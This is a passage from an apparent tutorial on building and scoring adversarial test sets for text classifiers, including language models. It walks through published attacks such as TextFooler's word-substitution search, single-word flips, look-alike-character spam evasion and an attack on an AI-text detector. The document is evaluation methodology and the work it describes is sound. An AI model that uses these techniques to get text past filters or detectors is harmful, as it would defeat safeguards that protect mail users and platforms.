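# Adversarial test sets for text classifiers: how to build them, score them and use them to compare language models

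## Why a high test score can hide a brittle classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Others decide whether a film review is favourable, or whether a news story belongs under business or technology. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, gives the example of a bank that wants a classifier to check its chatbot's replies for anything resembling financial advice before the customer sees them. The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly.

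A classifier can score above 90% accuracy on ordinary test data and then fail on the same texts after a change that no human reader would think relevant. Adversarial test sets are designed to find such failures. They contain labelled inputs altered, written or selected to make classifiers err.

### How accidental patterns get into the score

To build a classifier, developers usually collect texts, have people label them, and split them at random into a training set and a test set. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs largely match the labels in the training set. The developers then use the test set to see how the classifier does on texts it was not trained on. This guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against one that relies on an accidental pattern in the collected texts, because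 a random split more or less guarantees that the pattern will appear in both sets.

In an invented example, a team trains a sentiment classifier on reviews from two websites. Reviews on one site are mostly favourable and happen to use the word "film", while those on the other are mostly harsh and use "movie". The test set has 500 favourable reviews, of which 460 contain "film" and 40 contain "movie", and 500 unfavourable reviews, for which the numbers are reversed. A classifier that has learned only to label "film" reviews favourable and "movie" reviews unfavourable gets 920 of the 1,000 right, a score of 92%. It labels "A tender, funny film with a superb cast" favourable, but if "film" is replaced with "movie", it labels the sentence unfavourable, although the reviewer's opinion is unchanged. If the team swaps the two words throughout the test set, the classifier's accuracy drops to 8%.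 A second classifier that relies on words of praise and blame might score 88% both before and after the swap, yet it would rank below the first on the original test set.

The 1,000 original reviews are *original inputs*, meaning unaltered items from ordinary test data. The swapped reviews are *altered inputs*, which are originals that someone has changed to make a classifier err. An altered input is *valid* if careful human readers would still give it its recorded label. The swapped reviews are valid because the two words are synonyms. The *robustness gap* is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on their altered versions. It is 84 percentage points for the one-word classifier and zero for its rival. A classifier is *brittle* if it does well on ordinary data but fails when its inputs change in ways that should not affect the answer.

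In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcuts" for rules of the film-and-movie kind, which work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, a network can score well using shape, position or white pixels, so the score doesn't show which rule it learned. Geirhos and colleagues partly blame the standard training objective, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Collecting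 more data rarely removes the opportunity for shortcuts, because a larger dataset usually has the same biases as a smaller one.

### Shortcuts in real text data

The best-documented case in text comes from SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference. Crowd workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The classifier's task is to decide which of these relations holds, which should be nearly impossible without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with false hypotheses, probably because negating something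 is a quick way to write a false sentence. Some of the patterns may come from the instructions, whose example of a true hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors", two words that became markers of that label.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" items, which their premise-blind classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" items, which it had not. The best of three strong models of the day scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its score on the hard items is still far above guessing, so the model had learned something beyond the cues in the hypothesis, but the overall score overstated its ability. The hard items also contain shortcuts, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels.

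SNLI has not changed since, and, as expected, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top features for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by large language models (LLMs) also contain patterns that give away the label. Classifiers trained on one LLM's hypotheses did much better on other LLMs' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which may mean that LLMs have similar writing habits. If so, generating the training data with one LLM and the test data with another is a weaker check than it seems.

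*Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports real cases similar to the invented film example. Inserting the word "online" into business stories repeatedly made news classifiers label them as technology. When the researchers ran CLARE, an existing program that searches for damaging edits, on film reviews, 66% of its successful attacks changed only one word. Chandler reports that in some applications about 30 words, a thousandth of the classifier's 30,000-word vocabulary, could account for almost half of all label changes. Xu and colleagues' measure of a word's power counts every changed label, whether or not the sentence keeps its meaning, so part of that power may belong to words that ought to change the label.

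### How a model turns text into a label

Most current text classifiers are neural networks, either encoders or decoders. Both types split the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates the vectors with information from other tokens in the text.

An encoder model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or ModernBERT, reads the whole text in both directions, so its vector for "film" reflects the words before and after it. Encoders usually have under a billion parameters (weights). For classification, developers add a small layer called the classification head. It takes one vector that represents the whole text, often the vector of a special marker placed at the beginning, and computes a score for each label. The classifier then picks the label with the highest score.

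Most LLMs are decoders, trained originally to predict the next token, so each token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can draw on the full text. One way to get a label is to attach a classification head to that vector. The other is to end the input with a question, such as whether the review is positive or negative, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers as the next token.

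Encoders and decoders are both pretrained on large amounts of text without task labels. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task. The model predicts a label, and the training program compares it with the recorded one and adjusts the weights slightly to make the recorded label more probable. This repeats many thousands of times. The program may update all the weights or only a small set added for the purpose. A fine-tuned LLM has gone through this process, whereas prompting alone leaves an LLM's weights unchanged and supplies the task description, perhaps with a few solved examples, as part of the input.

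This difference affects which shortcuts a model can learn. Fine-tuning on the invented reviews would repeatedly show a model the film-and-movie pattern and favour using it. A prompted LLM never trains on those reviews, so it cannot learn the pattern from them, though it may bring other patterns from pretraining or pick one up from the examples in its prompt. Pretraining alone does not prevent a model from relying on shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues cite a dataset of arguments in which BERT relied on cues such as the word "not", and its performance fell to chance once the cues were removed. That evidence is several years old and comes from a model that is tiny by present standards, so it cannot establish how much a far larger fine-tuned LLM relies on such cues.

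### Adversaries, random noise and new sources of data

Work on deliberately altered inputs began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) and sets out to correct the many papers that date it to 2014 and the study of image classifiers. Spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their messages and to break up incriminating ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* describes this as a game in which every change has a drawback for the spammer, who makes it only if the benefit of getting past the filter outweighs that drawback. For instance, he won't disguise a message so heavily that it no longer sells his product.

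They also distinguished an adversary, whose changes depend on the classifier, from ordinary drift in the data, which happens whatever classifier is in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-ray scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. This counts as drift because nobody at the new hospitals had chosen scans to defeat the system. The film-review classifier's shortcut can be exposed either by drift, such as running it on reviews from a third website, or by an adversary who swaps "film" and "movie" because the classifier depends on them.

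Random noise usually does much less harm to a classifier than changes chosen to fool it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested what happens when a spammer pads a message with extra words. Random dictionary words made the message look *more* like spam, because a lot of spam already contained them. But adding 150 or fewer words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30 words.

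Their comparison of the two filters also gives a reason not to infer robustness from accuracy. The more accurate filter let through 31% less spam at the same rate of false alarms, but its most exploitable word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, against 13% for the other filter's. That suggests the more accurate filter was more fragile. When attackers had to guess words without any feedback, however, the less accurate filter was somewhat easier to beat, presumably because they seldom guessed the most damaging words.

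Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change to an image's pixel values that would produce a wrong label. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, chosen distortions with an average size of 0.058 made one of their handwritten-digit classifiers wrong every time, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. A classifier can therefore label randomly distorted inputs correctly and still fail when the changes are smaller but deliberately chosen.

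Researchers differ on how much such failures show. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took them to suggest that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. Geirhos and colleagues more cautiously treat a successful attack as a sign that something like shortcut learning may be happening. The cautious reading seems better, because these attacks look for a model's worst case, and a model can fail there while handling most inputs for good reasons.

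### Why text is harder to alter than images

An image is a grid of numbers, and every one of them can be changed by an amount too small to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) relies on this when it defines an adversarial example as an altered picture that lies at a very small mathematical distance from the original and looks identical to the human eye. An altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so nobody has to check whether the label is still correct.

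Text is discrete, so any edit is visible in principle, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning. In "A tender, funny film with a superb cast", replacing "film" with "movie" does not affect the verdict. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" is also a one-word edit, but it makes the verdict mixed at best, so a classifier that changed its label might well be right.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem in a related task, answering questions about a paragraph. They left the paragraph unchanged and added a sentence at the end that resembled the question but did not affect the answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence mentioned quarterback Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had correctly answered John Elway switched to Jeff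 Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers soon applied similar methods to classification, writing programs that search for word substitutions that cause errors and building collections such as Adversarial GLUE, on which language models score well below their usual level.

The Jeff Dean error is the reverse of the film-and-movie error. The film-review classifier is *oversensitive* because it treats two sentences with the same meaning as different. Jia and Liang's models were *overstable* because they failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. A test set made only of synonym swaps would not detect overstability.

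Jia and Liang required every altered example to stay close to the original in some sense and to have a recorded answer that a human would still judge correct. An image that stays close to the original almost always keeps its correct label, but a small change to a text can make the label wrong, so someone has to check it separately.

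## Choosing what to change in the inputs

Typos, rewording and padding can each make a classifier err, but the errors matter only if similar text could reach the classifier. Before changing any inputs, test builders therefore need a *threat model*, which states who might alter the input, what they know about the classifier, what they can change and how many attempts they get.

### What a spammer and a patient would change

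A spammer only wants the filter to mistake spam for legitimate mail. He can change almost anything as long as the message still sells the product, and he can send thousands of versions. He never sees the filter's internal scores, but he can open an account with the mail provider and check which versions arrive. Lowd and Meek's attackers needed to add far fewer words to get spam past the filter once they could send test messages. A test set for a spam filter should therefore start from spam, allow heavy rewriting and include changes found by trial and error.

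A clinic might use a classifier to sort patients' messages into emergency, urgent and routine. A patient with chest pain wants the correct label, knows nothing about the classifier and writes once. Her message may still differ from the training data because she types "chest pian", calls it "a tight feeling" or begins with two paragraphs about her bus journey. The test set should start from emergency messages, since labelling an emergency as routine is the worst error, and it should include the kinds of misspellings, lay terms and digressions that real patients write.

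The clinic might run a program that tries hundreds of synonyms to find the most damaging one, because a single missed emergency could be fatal. But no patient chooses words that way, so the clinic shouldn't present the resulting failure rate as the one patients will face. Some patients will also exaggerate to be seen sooner. Altered inputs can't test for that, because a message that describes an emergency should be labeled an emergency whether or not it is true.

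How robust a classifier appears can depend heavily on the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and can change. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector of AI-written text. With full access to the detector, including its gradients (which indicate how small changes to the input would affect the output), they ran a new search for each text and reversed the detector's classification 99.3% of the time. The resulting texts had broken syntax and nonsensical words that a human reader would easily notice. The researchers had no success when they looked for one ending that would work on every text. Adding quotation marks and attributions, which requires no knowledge of the detector, worked 8.5% of the time.

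Many attacks on text assume a *black-box* attacker, who falls between these extremes and can submit texts and see the outputs but not the weights. If the output includes a confidence score and not only a label, the attacker can tell that an edit is helping before the label changes. Xu and colleagues describe an insider who uses access to the classifier to work out which words are most damaging and leaks the list to outsiders, who then need far fewer attempts.

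### Edits made by rule

The easiest way to alter inputs is to have a program make the same kind of edit to every text, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, adding a web address or substituting look-alike characters. If a spammer replaces the Latin "a" in "casino" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, a reader sees no difference, but the model receives a different character and may split the word into unfamiliar tokens. Failures on typos and look-alikes show that a classifier depends on exact strings of characters, while failures after an irrelevant addition show that text with no bearing on the label can influence it.

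*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a more systematic approach that borrows from software testing. The tester lists the abilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names or misspellings, and writes up to three types of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple labelled examples of one behaviour. An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as replacing the place name in a complaint about an airline. A *directional test* makes a change that should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

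Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data, since they only compare predictions before and after the change. But a classifier can pass an invariance test by making the same wrong prediction both times.

CheckList produces many examples from templates. A tester can turn "I didn't love the food" into a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun. Three negations, four verbs and ten nouns then give 120 sentences, all with negative sentiment. A language model can suggest words for the slots, and the tester discards the unsuitable ones.

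In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models that had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on ordinary test data. Swapping two neighbouring letters produced failures on 4% to 10% of tweets, depending on the system, so a test set made up only of typos would have made all five look fairly robust. Adding random web addresses and user handles produced failures on 7% to 25%. On well-formed sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the commercial services failed at least 90% of the time and BERT 85% of the time, compared with 7% for RoBERTa.

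Some failures reflect the design of the test more than the quality of the models. BERT failed on 95% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian," and RoBERTa failed on 82%. Both had been trained on data with only positive and negative labels, so they had never learned to give a neutral answer. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds.

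Developers also can't use a failure rate on templates to estimate how often a classifier will err in use, because the tester decided how often each construction appears. And testers can only use templates to find failures they thought to look for, although a checklist seems to help them think of more. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

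### Searching for damaging substitutions

An automated search tests edits to a text on the classifier itself and keeps those that bring it closer to an error, so nobody has to guess which words matter. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced one such program, TextFooler, in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and later researchers have often used it as a baseline. It is designed for a black-box attacker who can submit any number of texts and read the classifier's confidence scores.

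One example from Jin and colleagues is a sentence from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The classifier, an older type of neural network called an LSTM, labelled it negative. Jin and colleagues print the sentence before and after the attack, and the scores below are invented to illustrate the steps in between. Suppose the classifier starts with a score of 0.95 for "negative".

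TextFooler first ranks the words by influence. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score falls:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

Here X is the text, w is the deleted word and F is the classifier's score for the original label. If the deletion changes the label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's influence. Suppose deleting "contrived" lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.70. Its influence is then 0.25, followed by "estranged" with 0.15, "totally" with 0.12 and "situations" with 0.10. The program ignores common function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would make the text ungrammatical.

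TextFooler then looks for substitutes for the most influential word, in this case "contrived". It represents words as vectors that place synonyms close together, and takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours of "contrived". Each must have a cosine similarity to "contrived" above 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

Two filters remove bad candidates. The first drops any word that is a different part of speech from the original, so the noun "contrivance" can't replace the adjective "contrived". The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate model to compare the new sentence with the old one, and drops the candidate if the two are too dissimilar.

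The program submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any change the label, it chooses the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. "Engineered" lowers the score to 0.78. No acceptable substitute for "estranged" lowers it further, so that word stays. Replacing "totally" with "fully" lowers the score to 0.64, and replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 0.46, which flips the label to positive.

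The published result is "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The English is slightly odd, but most readers would still take it as a complaint. The attack changed three of the twelve words, or 25%, which is more than the average of 15% for this classifier on film reviews.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. It needed an average of 166 queries per review for reviews of about 20 words, and 4,403 per article for news articles averaging 885 words. An attacker limited to ten queries can't run it, so a test set built this way would overstate the danger from that attacker.

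Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with ranking. Removing the sentence-similarity filter lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the altered texts were less similar to the originals. Even with both filters on, TextFooler sometimes picks the wrong sense of a word, so people still have to check the labels. For example, it replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

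*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 60 altered versions of a text. In each of about 20 rounds, it favours the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier, combines their edits and adds new ones at random. TextFooler works through the text only once and keeps early substitutions that turn out not to help, whereas the genetic algorithm can discard them in later rounds. In the best case, the genetic algorithm lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an earlier attack called BAE lowered it to 27.6%.

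But it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, and it has no filter for meaning or part of speech. In the paper's example, "green grapes are very tasty" becomes "green apples are highly tasty". This preserves the sentiment, but it would change the correct label if the classifier sorted groceries by type. Some of the extra "errors" from a less restricted search may therefore be correct responses to texts whose meaning has changed.

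### How much damage one word can do

When Xu and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT, 49% of the successful attacks on film reviews and 17% of those on news stories changed only one word. They defined two measures of vulnerability to such changes. A word's flip capability, κ, is the share of correctly classified texts whose predicted label can be changed by replacing a single word with that one. The classifier's robustness, ρ, is one minus the average κ across the vocabulary. For a four-word vocabulary with κ values of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0, ρ would be 0.9.

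Measuring κ exactly means trying every word in the vocabulary at every position in every text. For BERT, this took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news and 115 hours for film reviews. In these tests, 95% of words could each flip at least 6.5% of the news stories and 12.4% of the reviews, and the most powerful 0.1% could flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%. Chandler's "almost half" loosely restates the 49.4%, which is a share of reviews, not of label changes. Not all of these flips are failures, because κ also counts flips that alter a sentence's meaning.

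ρ came to 90.9% for news and 83.8% for film reviews, which sounds reassuring. But it is an average over all words, and an attacker will choose the worst ones. Xu and colleagues' own attack, SP-Attack, takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries them in every position, which gives 1,600 candidates for a 32-word review. It collects up to 50 versions that change the label and outputs the one that best preserves meaning and fluency. Its attack success rate, meaning the share of correctly classified texts that it turned into errors, was 82.7% on news and 93.5% on film reviews. The rates for CLARE, which can change several words, were 84.4% and 90.0%.

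Changing only one word also seems to preserve the correct label more often. Human raters judged that 87% of SP-Attack's news stories and 93% of its reviews kept their original label, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. The raters still rejected the label of about one in eight of SP-Attack's news stories.

Because exact measurement is slow, Xu and colleagues also wrote a faster method that uses gradients to predict which substitutions will work, tries the most promising first and stops after a long run of failures. It misses some substitutions that would work, so it tends to make the classifier look slightly more robust than it is. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company testing its own classifier has. The company's developers can act more easily on a list of suspicious words such as "online" than on thousands of strange sentences.

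### Items written by people

People can make jokes, write new arguments and imply things without stating them, which a word-swapping program can't do. Several projects have asked people to try to fool a model while seeing its answers. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked for Adversarial NLI, a dataset for natural language inference. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. If the model erred, the writer could explain why, and other people checked whether the item was sound.

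The researchers collected the data in three rounds against progressively stronger models. In the first round, writers targeted a large BERT model trained on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources. In the second and third rounds, they targeted a group of large RoBERTa models also trained on a fact-checking dataset and on the items from earlier rounds. At the time, models that scored over 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI scored no higher than 50% on the items from those two rounds. Some of that drop is expected because the writers had aimed their items at similar models.

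This method can find failures that nobody had thought to test for, but it takes a lot of work. In the later rounds, fewer than one in ten of the writers' attempts produced a confirmed error. The instructions also affect what people write. For a sentiment test, Kiela and colleagues asked some workers to edit a real review until the model misclassified it and others to write one from scratch, and the edited reviews were more varied in their language. For hate speech, where the correct label often depends on context, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. A clinic could similarly ask triage nurses to rewrite real messages, since the nurses know how patients write and which details make a case urgent.

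### Edits that should change the label

A classifier that gave every text the same label would pass every invariance test, because no edit could change its prediction. Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, catch this kind of failure. To build one, a test writer makes small edits that change the correct answer and records the new labels. In the triage example, a nurse might change "I am not short of breath" to "I am now short of breath", a one-letter edit that makes the message far more urgent.

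A classifier that gives both messages the same label is overstable, like Jia and Liang's question-answering models. Training against the other kind of failure can make this one more likely. Developers who teach a classifier to ignore every small misspelling may also teach it to ignore the difference between "not" and "now".

Some of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests work the same way. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to decide whether two questions are duplicates, and both models scored about 91% on ordinary test data. Replacing words with synonyms changed the models' answers for about 13% of pairs. Changing a person's name in only one of the two questions should make them different questions, but BERT failed on 35% of these pairs and RoBERTa on 30%. On template pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", BERT failed 98% of the time and RoBERTa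 34%.

Contrast sets are slow to write because the writer must judge whether each edit changes the correct label. Rules can help in simple cases such as swapped names, but a writer needs to know the task to see that "it eased when I sat down" and "it started when I sat down" might call for different responses.

### Grading the difficulty

The models in a comparison may all score close to 100% if every edit is mild, or close to zero if every edit is severe, and the test then can't distinguish between them. A set with several levels of difficulty avoids this and also shows the level at which each model starts to fail.

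Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, built a graded set for classifiers that decide whether a user's prompt concerns mathematics, code or general text, so that a larger system can send it to a suitable model. They took maths problems from a dataset called MATH500 and had GPT-4o disguise each one as a coding task, at three levels. Suppose that the original problem asks for the diagonal of a rectangle with sides 3 and 4:

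- The easy version keeps most of the wording, names a programming language and asks what value a function should return.
- The medium version opens with the header of a Python function and then describes the rectangle in ordinary prose.
- The hard version is a bug report about a misbehaving function, with headed sections, an example call and a closing comment from a reviewer. The facts about the rectangle appear under "context".

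At every level, the instructions required GPT-4o to preserve all the mathematical facts and the answer.

GPT-5 labelled 98% of the easy items as maths, 98% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Nano, a smaller model, scored 93%, 64% and 34%. The easy level alone would have made the two look nearly equal, but they differ by 34 points on the medium level. The easy level is more useful for weaker classifiers. A small trained network that used the internal vectors of Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, scored 12% on the easy level, 0.4% on the medium level and zero on the hard level.

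A graded set should include the unaltered originals as its lowest level. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored only 42.3% on the original MATH500 problems, having learned maths from a different dataset of simpler questions. Much of its error on the three disguised levels, where it scored 10.6%, 5.6% and zero, was therefore not caused by the disguise.

The set also has only one correct label, so a classifier can do well on it simply by favouring "maths". NormStat, one of Chen and colleagues' methods, compares the average size of an LLM's internal vectors with typical values for each category. Using Qwen3-32B, it scored 92% on the easy items and 81% on the medium ones, far above the small trained network. But it labelled only 25% of HumanEval problems as code, although all of them are real programming tasks. Each consists of a Python function header and a description, and the medium items look much the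 same. NormStat may therefore score well on them partly because it tends not to label text in that format as code. Adding real coding tasks disguised as maths would test this.

The hard level may not test the same thing as the others. The mathematics is intact, but the text now reads as a report of a faulty function rather than a request to solve a problem, and a person running the larger system might reasonably send it to a coding model. The recorded label, maths, comes from the original problem. It is right if labels describe the knowledge needed to answer, but doubtful if they describe what the user wants done.

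Chen and colleagues state that human readers can still recognise the items as maths, but they describe only a check by GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano that the levels were in the intended order. GPT-5's scores could mean that it missed the maths in a third of the bug reports, or that it detected the maths but chose "code" because the user seemed to want help with code. Asking people to label a sample from each level, without seeing the recorded labels, would help to decide between these explanations. If they also chose "code" for many of the hard items, those items would be ambiguous, and GPT-5's lower score wouldn't be evidence of brittleness.

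It would also help if each level changed only one thing. GPT-4o could make the easy versions up to one and a half times as long as the original, the medium ones up to twice as long and the hard ones up to four times as long. A model's scores could therefore fall from level to level because it handles long inputs poorly, even if the disguise doesn't mislead it. Chen and colleagues present the set as a controlled stress test rather than a simulation of typical attacks, which is fair. Few people would disguise a geometry problem as a bug report, but the set can still show whether a classifier responds to a prompt's vocabulary or its content, at least at the two lower levels.

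The ratings in the table below are rough judgements based on the studies in this section. A spam team would probably start with look-alikes and automated search, and a triage team with typos, edited patient messages and contrast sets.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Control over labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, look-alike characters and irrelevant additions | Very low | High for typos; look-alikes are realistic only where someone wants to evade the classifier | Strong, unless an edit happens to create a different word | Spelling, characters and distractions |
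| CheckList templates | Low per item once someone has written the template | Moderate; the sentences are plausible but very alike | Strong, because the template determines the label | Every ability the tester lists, and none that the tester forgets |
| Word-substitution search, such as TextFooler | Moderate; often hundreds of queries per text | Fits a persistent attacker who can see scores; some wording is awkward | Weak without human checks | Vocabulary, but not sentence structure or argument |
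| Single-word search, such as SP-Attack | High to rank the words, then low per text | Fits an insider or a developer testing their own model | Better than TextFooler's in human ratings, but imperfect | One-word changes only |
| People writing against a model | High, and higher as the model improves | Natural language, though written to deceive | Good if other people check each item | Very wide but uneven, and shaped by the model they faced |
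| Contrast sets | High; writers must know the task well | High if the edits resemble real differences between cases | Strong, because the writer sets the new label and can explain it | Small differences that should change the answer |
| LLM rewriting at graded levels | Low | Depends on the instructions; the bug reports are artificial | Weaker as the disguise deepens | Wording, format and genre |

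## Checking that the altered inputs keep their labels

If an edit changes a text's meaning so that its label no longer fits, and nobody updates the label, the test counts a correct prediction as an error.

Suppose a team alters 1,000 film reviews, keeps their original labels, and accidentally reverses the verdict in 200 of them. Model A classifies those 200 correctly and misclassifies 100 of the other 800. Its measured failure rate is 30%, because the 200 correct answers don't match the old labels and count as failures along with the 100 real errors. Its failure rate on the 800 valid inputs is only 12.5%.

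Model B misses all 200 reversals, so it gives the old label each time and is marked correct. It also gets 200 of the 800 valid inputs wrong. Its failure rate is therefore 20% on the whole test but 25% on the valid inputs. B scores better than A, even though it makes twice as many errors on the valid inputs.

Programs that search for damaging edits increase the share of test inputs with wrong labels, because they keep only the edits that change the classifier's answer. Suppose a program tries 1,000 edits, of which 50 change the correct label. A classifier that correctly changes its answer on those 50 and wrongly changes it on 50 of the other 950 produces 100 "successful attacks", half of them invalid. A better classifier that errs on only 10 of the 950 produces 60, and 83% of them are invalid. As classifiers become more robust, mistakes in the test may therefore account for a larger share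 of their apparent failures.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) provides some evidence of this effect. The researchers searched for sentences close to real ones on which a synonym swap would change a model's prediction. Human annotators gave the same sentiment before and after the swap for 85% of the real sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences the search found.

### What an edit should preserve

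*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the requirements that attacks on text try to meet into four constraints, and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. A limit on edit distance, the number of characters changed, rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's". The last constraint requires that the text not look suspicious. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails it because a reader would doubt that Shakespeare wrote it.

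The threat model determines which of these constraints matter. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, whereas a patient writing to a clinic may make any number of mistakes. Whether the text looks suspicious matters only if a person will see it and object. But every test needs correct labels, and the main reason to preserve an input's meaning is to keep its label correct. This doesn't always work. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

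Morris and colleagues then examined TextFooler and an earlier program, GeneticAttack. For each combination of program and dataset, they took 100 successful attacks and asked ten crowd workers about each one. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers set the threshold at an average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One of TextFooler's edits changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

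The altered texts often broke the other constraints too. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People shown a mix of original review sentences and TextFooler's versions could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues next built a stricter TextFooler. They ran more surveys to find the similarity scores at which people agreed that the meaning was unchanged, and so required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its substitute and 0.98 between the two versions of the text. They also added the grammar checker. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five datasets, the falls ranged from 71 to 88 percentage points.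 Most of the fall on film reviews came from the word threshold. Removing it raised the success rate to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

Some of the lost attacks were probably valid. Morris and colleagues print ten attempts chosen at random. In one, the original TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", which reverses the praise, and the stricter version rightly produced no attack. In another, the original fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Most readers would probably give both phrases the same label, but the stricter version lost that attack too. A team that needs many items may therefore do better to use looser thresholds and have people check the results.

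Loose thresholds can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than GeneticAttack's developers had reported for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler's advantage came from accepting worse edits. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose settings and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones.

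### How often readers give a different label

The most direct way to check a label is to ask people to label the altered text. A low rating for preserving meaning doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since a favourable review can lose much of its meaning and still sound favourable.

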